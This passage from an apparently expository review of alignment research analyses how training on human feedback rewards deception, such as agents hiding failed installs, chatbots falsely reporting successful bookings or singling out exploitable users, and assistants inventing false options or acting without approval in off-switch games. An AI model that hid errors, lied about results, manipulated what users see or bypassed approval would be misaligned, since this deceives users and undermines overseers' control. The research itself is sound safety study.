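The selected policy looks better than the optimal one but is actually worse, so its left side is larger. Its right side must then be larger too, which means that $\bar E^+$ has gone up or $\bar E^-$ has gone down. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a bound: a worse policy can look best only if the error in its favour grows by at least as much as its true value falls.

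The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. Treating RLHF as maximizing $J_{\text{obs}}$ also assumes that a Boltzmann-rational person provides unlimited comparisons and that the training method treats her as having seen everything. She can hold any belief, reasonable or not. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not assign probabilities to complete sequences of events, but expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

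The problem disappears if she knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly, because her errors then cancel out on average. She would then be like the supervisor in the drawer example who knew that bad robots had copied the check. But if she already knew how the policy behaved, she would have little need to watch the clips.

### Hiding a failed installation

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, a software agent installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a programming toolkit that needs the driver. The driver is worth 1 to the user. Installing CUDA adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The user sees only a log, where the agent can let errors appear or suppress them. A suppressed failure subtracts another 1.

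If the log mentions the driver but not CUDA, either the agent stopped after the driver, for a total of 1, or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the failure, for a total of −5. Suppose the user thinks these equally likely. A silent log then appears to be worth −2. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the policies compare as follows:

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value | Apparent value |
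|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

A logged failure counts as −4 and a hidden one only as −2, so RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation of 1.5. It continues until the user is more than 5/6 sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. (An assistant that truly shares a person's goals can also have reasons to limit what she sees, but here hiding errors only leaves the user worse off.)

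A more suspicious user does not always get a better result. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the driver. Stopping is worth 1, but to a user who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, it appears to be worth −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging the error is worth −2.5 and appears to be worth the same, while hiding the error appears to be worth about −2.9. RLHF therefore selects an installation that will probably fail, just to show that the agent isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, and it leaves the user 3.5 worse off than stopping would.

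With odds this poor, no level of suspicion leads to the right policy. The robot hides errors from a trusting user and makes pointless attempts for a suspicious one. Hiding errors always appears better than stopping, because a hidden failure looks exactly like stopping and a success looks much better.

Lang and colleagues also tried giving the training method a correct model of what the user could see and believe. In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had selected the wrong policy, this method found the right one in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the selected policy still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the user's feedback cannot show how much each kind of success is worth. In practice, a designer would also have to find out what each user believes.

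### The same incentive in language models

Language models often use software tools that their users cannot see. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot to book travel and other services with a tool that always returned an error. Other language models played the users and gave feedback. They tended to react badly when the chatbot mentioned the error, and it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

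The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of them, for instance by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Like the white lines, the filter closed one gap in the evidence, but here the chatbot learned to exploit another.

In a separate therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise them and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. A supervisor who tested it by posing as an ordinary user would probably have approved of it. These experiments included no real users, so they show what training on such feedback can produce but not how often real people give it.

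*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. Afterwards, more than 80% of its answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In the Marketplace test, all four kinds of misleading language the study measured also became more common, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

The best-known and most disputed experiment with human evaluators is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Experienced programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model during training for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The programs became hardly any more correct, but evaluators approved of them more often, and the share of incorrect programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to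 47.9%. Some of these programs passed every test the evaluator wrote and were harder to read, which left people more dependent on the tests.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll also co-led the booking study. Wen and colleagues' figures may still show how badly evaluators do when a program is fitted too closely to their tests, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such programs.

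The most direct remedy is for another person or model to check what the evaluator cannot see. Li and colleagues train a second model, the monitor, to read the full record of an agent's actions and point out any deception. A third model, the verifier, checks each accusation against the record. When the verifier accepts an accusation, the monitor receives a reward and the agent receives a penalty. They prove that honest behaviour is the only stable outcome if the penalty outweighs what the agent gains by deceiving and the verifier's errors are small enough.

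In a role-playing test, their method reduced deception by 26.0% more than the best alternative. It also worked when the monitor was weaker than the agent, although all the models were small by current standards. The monitor can only help if the record contains what the evaluator missed. A monitor viewing the simulated hand through the same camera could have made the same mistake as the people. A second camera or a contact sensor would have shown the gap between the hand and the object.

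## An assistant that blocks part of what the human sees

The software agent hid its failed CUDA installation because training rewarded it for looking successful. An assistant that wants exactly what its user wants gains nothing by looking successful, but it may still have reasons to hide things from her. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that in some games the best possible assistant has to hide things from the human, even when the human makes no mistakes.

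In the usual assistance game, both players see the state of the world. Here, each player sees only its own observations, such as a log, a list or a sensor reading, and the assistant's actions can affect what the human observes. The human and the assistant still share the same payoff.

A shared payoff often makes the assistant more open. In one of the paper's examples, the assistant works on a remote machine with logging turned off. It can try to install CUDA right away or turn logging on first. The install succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and both players get 0. With a log, she runs it only after a successful install, which is worth 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore turns logging on, even though half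 the time the log will show that the install failed.

### Comparing an action with a more open one

An action interferes with observations if the assistant has another action that changes the world in the same way, earns the same immediate reward and leaves the human better informed. This definition excludes cases where the assistant has to choose between informing her and getting something done. For example, closing a blind to keep a room cool also blocks her view, but it isn't interference, because the room would heat up with the blind open.

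"Better informed" has an exact meaning here, from the statistician David Blackwell. One observation $X$ is at least as informative as another, $Y$, if someone who saw only $X$ could imitate $Y$ by deleting details or adding random noise. Formally, there must be a function $F$, possibly random, such that $F(X)$ has the same distribution as $Y$ in every state of the world. $X$ is strictly more informative if, in addition, $Y$ can't be used to imitate $X$ in this way. For example, someone who reads 18.4 degrees on a thermometer can report "above 15", but someone told only "above 15" can't recover the 18.4.

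### Passing on information by leaving things out

In the paper's main example, a user has typed a command that lists ten versions of CUDA and shows which ones she can install. Only some are available, and only some of those work with the other software on her machine. The assistant knows which versions are compatible, but it can only remove versions from the list before she sees it. She then picks one, and she and the assistant each get 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't.

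Suppose four versions are available and one of them is compatible. If the assistant leaves the list alone, the user has a one in four chance of picking the right version. If it removes the three incompatible ones, she installs the one that remains. Removing anything counts as interference, because the assistant could have left the full list in place without penalty. Yet removing the incompatible versions is part of every optimal policy pair in this game. The user can install any version she sees, without learning a code or knowing that the assistant has changed the list.

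This first incentive depends on the assistant having private information. If the human can use her own observations to work out everything the assistant observes, there is always an optimal pair in which the assistant never interferes. The same is true if the assistant can send her unlimited messages, since it can then tell her which versions are compatible and leave the list alone.

Emmons and colleagues doubt that messages will always be enough in practice, because they take time to read and the two sides may misunderstand each other. This objection is weak in the case of ten CUDA versions, where a mark beside each incompatible one would take no longer to read, but stronger for an assistant that searches thousands of web pages and returns a summary. Communication also makes planning easier. Finding an optimal pair of policies for two players with separate information is NEXP-hard in general,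 but if they share all their information, the problem becomes one for a single planner, which is probably much easier.

### Why the full list can be worse

According to Good's theorem, free information cannot make a single decision-maker worse off in expectation, because she can always ignore it. The CUDA example seems to contradict this, since the full list leaves the user worse off even though she could also ignore the extra versions.

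The human can't ignore the incompatible versions herself because she doesn't know which they are. When the assistant removes versions based on what it knows, she can learn about compatibility from which ones are missing. Restoring them shows her more of what is available but removes that information about compatibility. She couldn't reconstruct either list from the other, so neither is more informative in Blackwell's sense.

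The first definition misses this because it considers each action alone. Someone who finds version 7 missing, and has no idea why, knows less than someone who can see it. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which applies to the assistant's policy, its whole rule for choosing actions based on what it has seen. A policy interferes if, at some step, a different policy would have had the same effects on the world and the reward but left a human who knows the assistant's policy better informed. Removing exactly the incompatible versions is interference under the first definition but not under the second.

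With this definition the classic result holds again. Emmons and colleagues proved that every such game has an optimal pair in which the assistant's policy does not interfere. Take an optimal pair in which it does, and replace the assistant's rule with the more informative one. The human can then blur the new observation herself, pretend that she saw the old one, and act as before. The payoff is unchanged, so the more open pair is optimal too. (One rule might be more informative than another without end, so the full proof picks the optimal rule that leaves her least uncertain about the state.)

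The second definition can also count doing nothing as interference. For example, an assistant that knows a door is locked could visibly try the handle, which would inform the human without changing the door. If it doesn't try the handle, it withholds that information.

In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez shows that individual signals in a signalling game can meet a standard definition of deception even when the complete code balances the interests of sender and receiver fairly. He thinks it makes little sense to call a sender manipulative based on single signals.

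All this assumes that the assistant's messages reach only someone who shares its payoff. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, study advice that an attacker can also hear. In one game, a defender and an attacker each search one of two places for a treasure. If only the defender learns where it is, her average payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4, but if both learn, it stays at 1/2. In another game, where the attacker also hears all the advice, full disclosure leaves the defender's average payoff at 1/2, while disclosing carefully selected facts raises it to 3/4. Emmons and colleagues' games therefore leave out one reason for an assistant to withhold information, which is that its user's opponent may hear it too.

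### Finding out what a short-sighted user wants

The second incentive comes from the human's private information. In the office-supplies example, the human gave up a little immediate value to teach the robot what she wanted. Many users won't do that. Emmons and colleagues say a human acts naively if she chooses the action with the highest immediate value whenever her choice has no effect on the state of the world.

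In one example, a user wants to run a job on a computing cluster and can choose between two machines. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary ones (CPUs), and a little about whether a CPU is made by AMD or Intel. The assistant knows neither preference. Later it must choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her, and the right choice will be worth 10.

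Today both machines happen to be CPU machines, one from each maker. If the assistant shows her this, she picks her favourite brand and it learns nothing about the preference that matters. But it can make one of them look like a GPU machine. Her choice then reveals what it needs to know, although she gets her favourite brand only by luck. If the assistant initially considers each preference equally likely, the average payoffs are:

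| What the assistant does | Her choice today | The assistant's later choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the real machines | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Shows a false choice between GPU and CPU | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Asks which she prefers, then shows the real machines | 1 | 10 | 11, minus the cost of asking |

The kitchen robot that fetched a spoon also steered people towards a revealing choice, but that choice was real, whereas this assistant invents one. This is interference at both levels, since she would have learned more under a policy of showing the real machines.

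The assistant doesn't need the false choice if the human plays optimally. She could pick the first machine if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs, whatever the brands. That also earns 10.5, but only if she and the assistant have somehow agreed on this code and she is willing to overrule her taste in brands. The false choice is also unnecessary if she can tell the assistant what she prefers. Messages from the assistant to her don't help, because she is the one who has the missing information. With an unlimited channel in both directions, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the human takes everything at face value, acts naively and faces no interference of either kind.

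Emmons and colleagues consider why the assistant doesn't just ask. They accept that one question is reasonable, but they have in mind assistants that make many decisions, and asking every time would be a nuisance. The last row of the table suggests that this defence is narrow, because asking is better whenever the nuisance to her is less than 0.5, a twentieth of what the later choice is worth. One answer about a stable preference would also serve for many later choices.

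### Giving an error-prone user an easier choice

The third incentive can arise when neither side has private information, as long as the human makes mistakes. In the paper's example, she must run a command with one of two flags. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that identifies the better flag but not how much better it is. Showing the summary is the interfering action, because anyone could write the summary from the manual alone.

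A perfectly rational human would pick the right flag after reading either. The paper's human is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, so she is more likely to err when less is at stake:

| What she reads | Value of the better flag, as she sees it | Chance that she picks it | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 7 (half the time) | 99.9% | 3.86 overall |
| | 1 (half the time) | 73.1% | |
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |

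When the manual shows that the difference is small, she becomes careless. The summary hides this and keeps her attentive every time. The gain is less than 2%, and it never gets much larger in this example. It peaks at about 0.09 when $\beta$ is around 1.3, then shrinks towards zero as she becomes perfectly reliable. When $\beta$ is below about 0.77, the manual is better.

Emmons and colleagues proved that this pattern is general for a single decision. If a human's choices are close enough to random, extra information never makes her result worse. If she is very reliable, and all she would learn from the information is how much better the best option is, then withholding it helps. An assistant would therefore have this reason to withhold information from a fairly competent user but not from one who chooses almost at random, which is the opposite of what most people would expect.

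The result depends entirely on the assumption that someone who knows one flag is worth 1 and the other 0 will still pick the worthless one 27% of the time. The paper's informal explanation is that a long manual is easier to misread, which is plausible, but the formula doesn't include length. Real people may read a two-line summary more accurately than a manual, and an assistant would then have a stronger reason to shorten the manual than the formula provides.

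### How much to hide

To see how these incentives trade off, Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice among five products. Each product has two attributes, both random numbers between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The human sees the first attribute of every product, and the assistant sees the second attribute of some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the human chooses from the rest according to the first attribute, making Boltzmann-rational errors. The assistant's best policy is to hide the products with the lowest second attributes, counting any it can't see as 0.5.

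Hiding a weak product passes on what the assistant knows, but may remove one that only the human could recognise as good. Over 30,000 trials for each setting, whether the benefit outweighed the loss depended on how reliably she chose. When $\beta = 0.01$ and the assistant could see two of the second attributes, it did best by hiding four of the five products, which amounts to choosing for her. A nearly random choice among all five earns about 1.00 on average, while the assistant's favourite earns 1.21. As she became more reliable, the loss from hiding so many products outweighed the gain.

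The incentive also grew with the assistant's private information. When it had none, every extra product it hid lowered the payoff. When it had more, it did better by hiding more, though only up to a point. The limiting case of a human who always picks the highest first attribute on display is simple enough to calculate exactly:

| Second attributes the assistant sees | Hides 0 | Hides 1 | Hides 2 | Hides 3 | Hides 4 |
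|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Two | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.21 |
| All five | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.33 |

An assistant that has no information beyond what the human has should hide no products, one that sees two attributes should hide one, and one that sees all five should hide two or three. These results come from a single toy game with a simulated human, and Emmons and colleagues leave tests with people and with other games to future work.

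### Why they do not call it deception

Emmons and colleagues chose the word "interference" because the human in their model need not end up with false beliefs. If she knows the assistant's policy, she can treat the assistant as a part of the world whose behaviour she can predict. She adds its observations and actions to the list of things she can't see directly, and applies Bayes' rule to all of them together. This covers interfering actions too, because she knows how likely the assistant is to take them. Her beliefs are therefore calibrated, so 70% of the things she considers 70% likely turn out to be true. Interference makes her less certain, they write, but "doesn't break the calibration".

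She doesn't need to know the assistant's policy exactly. If the assistant changes its policy between rounds, knowing the starting policy and how the assistant updates it is enough. If she is unsure which policy it follows, a calibrated prior is enough, one that gives each policy the probability with which assistants actually follow it.

Some invented numbers for a single CUDA version show how much depends on this. Let the version be available with probability 0.8 and, independently, compatible with probability 0.5. The assistant removes it if it is incompatible. The user finds it missing from the list and wonders whether it is available after all:

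| What she assumes about the assistant | Her probability that the missing version is available |
|---|---|
| It removes incompatible versions | 67% |
| It is equally likely to do that or to show everything | 50% |
| It shows everything | 0% |

If every assistant filters the list, only the first answer is calibrated. The second would be right on average if half of them did. The third takes the list at face value, which Emmons and colleagues call observing naively.

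The third user still installs a version that works, and the paper counts it as a merit of this example that the pair plays optimally even when the human observes naively. But the guarantee covers only her payoff in this game, not her beliefs. If she next has to decide whether to upgrade the other software to work with the missing version, she won't consider it, because she is certain that the version isn't there.

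### Users who take the list at face value

Whether the third user has been deceived depends on what deception means, and economists don't all tie it to irrational beliefs. By the definition of Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, a message $m$ is deceptive if the sender could have sent another message $n$ that would have left the receiver closer to the truth. More exactly, her beliefs after $m$ must be a mixture

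$$\mu(\cdot \mid m) = p\,\mu(\cdot \mid n) + (1-p)\,\rho,$$

where $p$ is less than 1, $\rho$ is some belief that rules out the true state, and $n$ would have left the true state possible. A receiver who reasons perfectly and knows the sender's strategy can still be deceived in this sense. Sobel also allows for deception that benefits her, as when a doctor keeps back the details of a terminal diagnosis.

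This definition gives mixed answers for the three examples. Hiding an available but incompatible CUDA version deceives the user who takes the list at face value, since showing it would have corrected her. It does not deceive the user who knows the policy, because she would wrongly conclude that the version was compatible if it appeared on the list. The false GPU machine deceives both users. If the four possible pairs of machines are equally likely and the assistant disguises either CPU machine at random, a user who knows the policy gives a 50% chance that the GPU machine on her screen is real. She would have learned from an honest display that it isn't, as long as she believed the display. The short summary of the manual also counts as deceptive for everyone, which suggests that the definition is too broad for everyday use, since few people would feel deceived by a true summary when the manual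 is a click away.

So the argument against calling this deception works well for the filtered list when the user is informed, but poorly for the invented machine. Calibrated beliefs can also be nearly useless. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* discusses a predator that copies its prey's mating signal. Once the prey allow for the copying, the signal no longer misleads them, but it doesn't help them tell a mate from a predator either. The supervisor who knew that bad robots copied the check at the drawer was in the same position.

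Experiments suggest that many people would behave like the third user. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which a sender could tell a receiver what they knew or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and without repeated feedback many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, found that a substantial fraction of participants considered only the information in front of them and ignored how it had been selected. Enke's 2017 draft reports that some people corrected fully for what they hadn't seen, while many gave exactly the answers of someone who ignored it completely. Neither experiment involved an assistant working for the participant, and people might be even less suspicious of such an assistant.

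Feedback could help the third user detect filtering. Each time she installs a listed version and it works, she gains evidence of filtering, because half the versions on an unfiltered list would fail. If she begins with a 10% suspicion that the assistant filters, five successes in a row raise it to 78%. If she begins with no suspicion, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero however many installations succeed, and she attributes the successes to luck or a well-kept list. The false GPU machine is harder to learn about, because in the example she never finds out what her actual options were.

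If she finds out, she may misjudge the assistant. An assistant that invented a machine to learn her preferences looks to her like one that shows false information to cover a mistake, and she has good reason to stop the second kind.

Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. For the CUDA list, the assistant could add one line saying that it has hidden some incompatible versions, with a button to show them. The user would keep the benefit of the filter and know what was missing. Labelling the false GPU machine as invented would defeat its purpose, because the user would no longer have a reason to choose by her real preference, and the assistant might as well ask her. A general warning that some displays are invented would still leave her that reason, since for all she knew the machine might be genuine.

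## A file-deleting assistant that sometimes acts without waiting for approval

An assistant that wants exactly what its user wants can still have reasons to limit what she sees or to act without consulting her. In the original off-switch game, the robot lost nothing by waiting for a rational human to decide, because she knew what its action was worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, keeps the same rules but lets each player know something the other doesn't.

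Each player first receives a private observation. As before, the assistant then acts at once, switches itself off or waits for the human's decision. Their shared payoff depends on the true state of the world and on whether the action takes place. The paper describes acting at once as disabling the off switch, though in its main example the assistant only runs some code without asking.

### Running legacy code without asking

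A user wants to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant doesn't know which. The assistant has code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code that works only on 1.0 or modern code that works only on 2.0. The user can't tell which code it has. Working code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0, which is faster. Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code fails harmlessly on version 2.0. Not running the code is worth 0.

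| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for her approval. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approves on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The code therefore runs only in the two cases in the bottom row, and the average value over all four cases is $(-1+5)/4 = 1$.

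Suppose the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. She still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, but the pair also gets the 3 from legacy code on version 1.0. The average rises to $(3-1+5)/4 = 7/4$, and no other pair of strategies has an average that high.

Refusing on version 1.0 is sensible given what she knows, but it blocks legacy code that would have worked. On version 2.0, running legacy code without asking leaves her no worse off than asking would, because she would have approved it anyway. The assistant therefore gains by not asking, even though she makes no reasoning errors.

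The assistant could instead tell her what kind of code it has. She would then approve exactly the two cases that work, and the average would rise to 2, with the assistant asking every time. The pair would also average 2 if she mentioned her version when she made the request, because the assistant could then run the code if it matched and discard it if it didn't, without ever asking her. One line of information from either side is enough, and whoever receives it can make the decision alone. A designer who wants the user to keep the decision should therefore have the assistant report what it knows, not just collect more information from her.

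### What a request for approval tells her

Once the assistant runs legacy code without asking, the user can infer from a request for approval that the code is modern. If she has version 1.0, she now knows that she would lose 5 by approving, whereas before she expected to lose 1 on average. In this game, she refuses with or without the extra information.

In another of the paper's examples, two digits are each 1 or 2 with equal probability. The human sees the first and the assistant sees the second. The action is worth 2 if the digits differ and −1 if they match. Whichever digit she sees, the action is worth 0.5 on average, so she would always approve if the assistant always waited. If the assistant instead acts when it sees a 1 and asks for approval when it sees a 2, she can infer from a request that it sees a 2. She then approves if she has a 1 and refuses if she has a 2. This raises the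 average from 0.5 to 0.75, because she now refuses when both digits are 2, although her own digit gave her no reason to refuse.

The opposite code, in which waiting means a 1, works equally well. As with the red and blue buttons, the partners need to use the same code. If the assistant follows one and the human assumes the other, their average falls to 0, which is worse than if the assistant always waited and she always approved.

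A request for approval can also serve as a warning. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), an assistant that asks only when there is a hazard reveals the hazard by asking. If it always asks, the request doesn't change the human's belief about whether there is a hazard. So a supervisor who insists on approving everything keeps control of each decision but loses the information that a selective request would have given her.

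### When one player can decide alone

Garber and colleagues extend the original off-switch result with a condition they call redundancy. The assistant's observation $O^A$ is redundant if it adds nothing about the state $S$ to what the human's observation $O^H$ already reveals:

$$P(S \mid O^H, O^A) = P(S \mid O^H)$$

If the assistant's observation is redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the assistant always waits. If the human's observation is redundant instead, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant never waits. In both cases, the better-informed player can do at least as well alone as the two could together, even if neither knows the full state.

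The original off-switch game meets the first condition, since the robot knows nothing about the value of its action that the human doesn't. The human's rationality was therefore only part of the reason for the robot to wait. In the file-deletion game the human is just as rational, but each player observes something the other doesn't.

Better sensors and faster computers would not necessarily remove an assistant's need to wait for approval, because the human's observation includes her own preferences. An assistant could know far more than she does about her computer and still not know which files she would miss. In this model, an assistant that knew everything she knew, including what she wanted, would have no reason to ask.

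### Why better information can mean less waiting

The assistant should not always wait more often if the human learns more or if the assistant knows less, although these two results suggest that it should. Garber and colleagues found counterexamples to both claims.

In a variant of the file-deletion game, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely.

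| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the user sees only the first digit of the version number. Running code on a version that starts with 1 loses 0.75 on average, so she refuses on those versions and approves on version 2.0. The assistant's best policy is to wait every time, which gives the pair an average payoff of 1. If it ran type A code without asking, it would gain 1 on version 1.0 but lose 2 on version 1.1.

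If she sees the full version number, she still refuses on version 1.0 but now approves on 1.1, where running the code is worth 0.5 on average. Because she can't see the code type, she also approves type A on 1.1, which loses 2. She used to prevent that loss by refusing. Now that she doesn't, running type A without asking is never worse for the assistant than waiting, and it gains 1 on version 1.0. The assistant therefore waits for approval only with type B, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. If it had always waited, her better information would have raised the average only to 7/6.

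The example of a less-informed assistant involves a program that tries to fix all the bugs in a user's code but sometimes adds new ones. The user knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the assistant can see how many bugs there are. All six combinations are again equally likely.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An assistant that can tell all three levels apart waits if there are few or some bugs and acts at once if there are many. Novices approve and experts refuse, so it attempts the repair exactly when that helps, for an average of 11/6.

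Suppose the assistant can't tell whether there are some bugs or many. For an expert, the repair loses 1 in one of those cases and gains 2 in the other, so it is worth doing on average. The assistant acts at once in both cases and waits only when there are few bugs, which is a third of the time instead of two thirds. The average falls to 5/3 because the assistant can no longer pick out the cases with some bugs, where asking was useful.

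Garber and colleagues explain both examples in the same way. What the players know determines which sets of situations they can single out for action. When one of them learns more, they may be able to single out a better set, which can require the assistant to wait more often or less often. They also prove that, if both players choose optimally, better information for either one never lowers the payoff, even when it makes the assistant wait less often.

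### Messages that lead to less waiting

If the assistant can tell the human everything it has seen, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always waits, since she then has all of its information. But allowing it only a few messages can make it wait less than it would with none.

In the paper's example, the assistant sees A1, A2 or A3, and the human sees one of four equally likely signals, B1 to B4. A1 and A2 are equally likely and can be very rare, but the stakes are high when they occur. The table shows each payoff multiplied by the probability of its column. The pair's average payoff is the sum of the cells where the action goes ahead, divided by 4.

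| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| B2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| B3 | −10 | −10 | 1 |
| B4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With no messages, the assistant waits every time and the human approves only when she sees B4, for an average of 7.5. If the assistant can send one of two messages, it can wait in A1 and A2, tell her which one it has seen, and act at once in A3. She can then also approve B1 in A1 and B2 in A2, and the average rises to 9.75. If A1 and A2 each occur 5% of the time, the assistant waits only 10% of the time. With a third message, it can report everything, wait every time and average 10.25.

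Two messages can't distinguish three situations. By acting immediately in A3, the assistant can use both messages for the situations where a mistake would cause the largest losses, but it accepts some small losses in A3.

However, the proof doesn't account for a tie. The assistant could wait every time and use one message for A1 and the other for both A2 and A3, which again averages 9.75. So with these numbers, adding messages allows less waiting but doesn't require it. Changing the 1 in the table to 1.5 breaks the tie in favour of acting at once, so the general claim still holds.

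Limiting what the human can say can also make the assistant wait less. In an example with larger tables, it waits 40% of the time when she can send one of two messages, but only 20% when she can send none. Without a message, it switches itself off the other 80% of the time and never acts without asking, because a wrong action would reduce the payoff by 30. With a message, it acts without asking 20% of the time. Garber and colleagues count only how often the assistant waits, so by their measure the extra caution counts as less deference. Someone worried about machines that avoid shutdown would probably prefer the assistant that gets no message, even though it waits less.

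### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant acting without the user can be a concern even if it maximises her payoff, because a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. For example, suppose legacy code on version 2.0 deletes the wrong files. The user knows that her loss would be 9, but the assistant still puts it at 1. If it asked every time, she would refuse on both versions and lose nothing. If it followed the policy that seemed to be worth 7/4, her true average payoff would be −0.25. Waiting protects her against errors in the assistant's objective, but the model leaves out this benefit because it assumes that the objective is correct.

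The guarantee that an assistant with redundant observations can always wait also depends on the model's assumptions that asking carries no penalty and that the human is rational. If asking does carry a penalty, or if the human makes mistakes, an assistant that is nearly sure of the answer may do better by acting. The file-deletion result is more robust, because the assistant already prefers to run legacy code without asking, and a penalty for each question only strengthens that preference. It would still ask about modern code as long as the penalty was less than 2.5, the average value of the human's answer.

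Both players also know the structure of the game, and in an optimal pair the human's strategy fits the assistant's. She needs this knowledge to interpret a request in the game with two digits, but many people may not reason that many steps ahead. Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand tended to reason only one or two steps ahead. So they also consider a human who decides from her own observation and ignores that the assistant chose to ask. She makes the same choices as before in the file-deletion game, its three-version variant and the bug-fixing example, so the assistant still acts without her in the same cases.

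But better information can leave such a person worse off. In one example, the pair's average payoff is 1/2 when she can't tell two situations apart and 1/3 when she can. If she can tell them apart, she always refuses in the one where the action is bad on average, even if the assistant asks only when the action would be good. The assistant would have a reason to keep her less informed, as in the games where it interfered with what the human saw.

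The game lasts only one round, so the user can't respond when the assistant runs code without her approval. In practice, she might stop using it or restrict what it can do. Garber and colleagues leave open how often situations like their examples arise in real life. Finding an optimal pair is NP-hard even in this simple game, so a real system might not find one and could behave differently.

### When the human sends the message

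In the file-deletion game, information passes from the assistant to the human when it asks for approval. In their signalling-game version of the off switch, Benavoli and colleagues make the human the sender and the robot the receiver. Her message is a list of choices between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot uses these choices to estimate how much she would like any given recipe. It then compares a new recipe with her usual one and can make the new one, do nothing, or let her decide. Its best choice depends on whether she makes errors and whether it is certain of her tastes:

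| | Robot is certain of her tastes | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She makes no errors | Letting her decide is as good as the best alternative | Letting her decide is always optimal |
| She sometimes errs | Letting her decide is never optimal | Depends on her errors and its uncertainty |

Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned a user's tastes from 30 of her error-prone choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her tastes never let her decide. Three other methods also tracked how uncertain the estimate was, and all three let her decide some of the time, with little difference between them. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should not rely on models that make predictions without measuring uncertainty. They also found that if communication carries a penalty, a robot that is certain of her tastes never lets her decide, even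 if she makes no errors.

This robot can always defer to a human who makes no errors because it has no information that she lacks. Everything it knows about her tastes comes from her own message. If it also knew that the butter had gone off and couldn't tell her, this guarantee would no longer apply. She has no reason to mislead the robot, because it uses her message only to serve her. The model therefore covers what the robot learns from the human but leaves out what she might learn from the robot's decision to ask.

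*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, questions whether her choices reveal her preferences accurately. It considers people who care about several things and have no fixed way to trade them off. Suppose a shop assistant deciding on a refund cares about the shop's money and the customer's goodwill. Refusing scores 6 for money and 2 for goodwill, and a refund scores 2 for money and 6 for goodwill. If she has to choose, she refuses when money seems slightly more important that day and gives the refund when goodwill does. A robot that sees her give different answers to the same question will conclude that she makes errors, and if it is also certain of her preferences, it will never let her decide.

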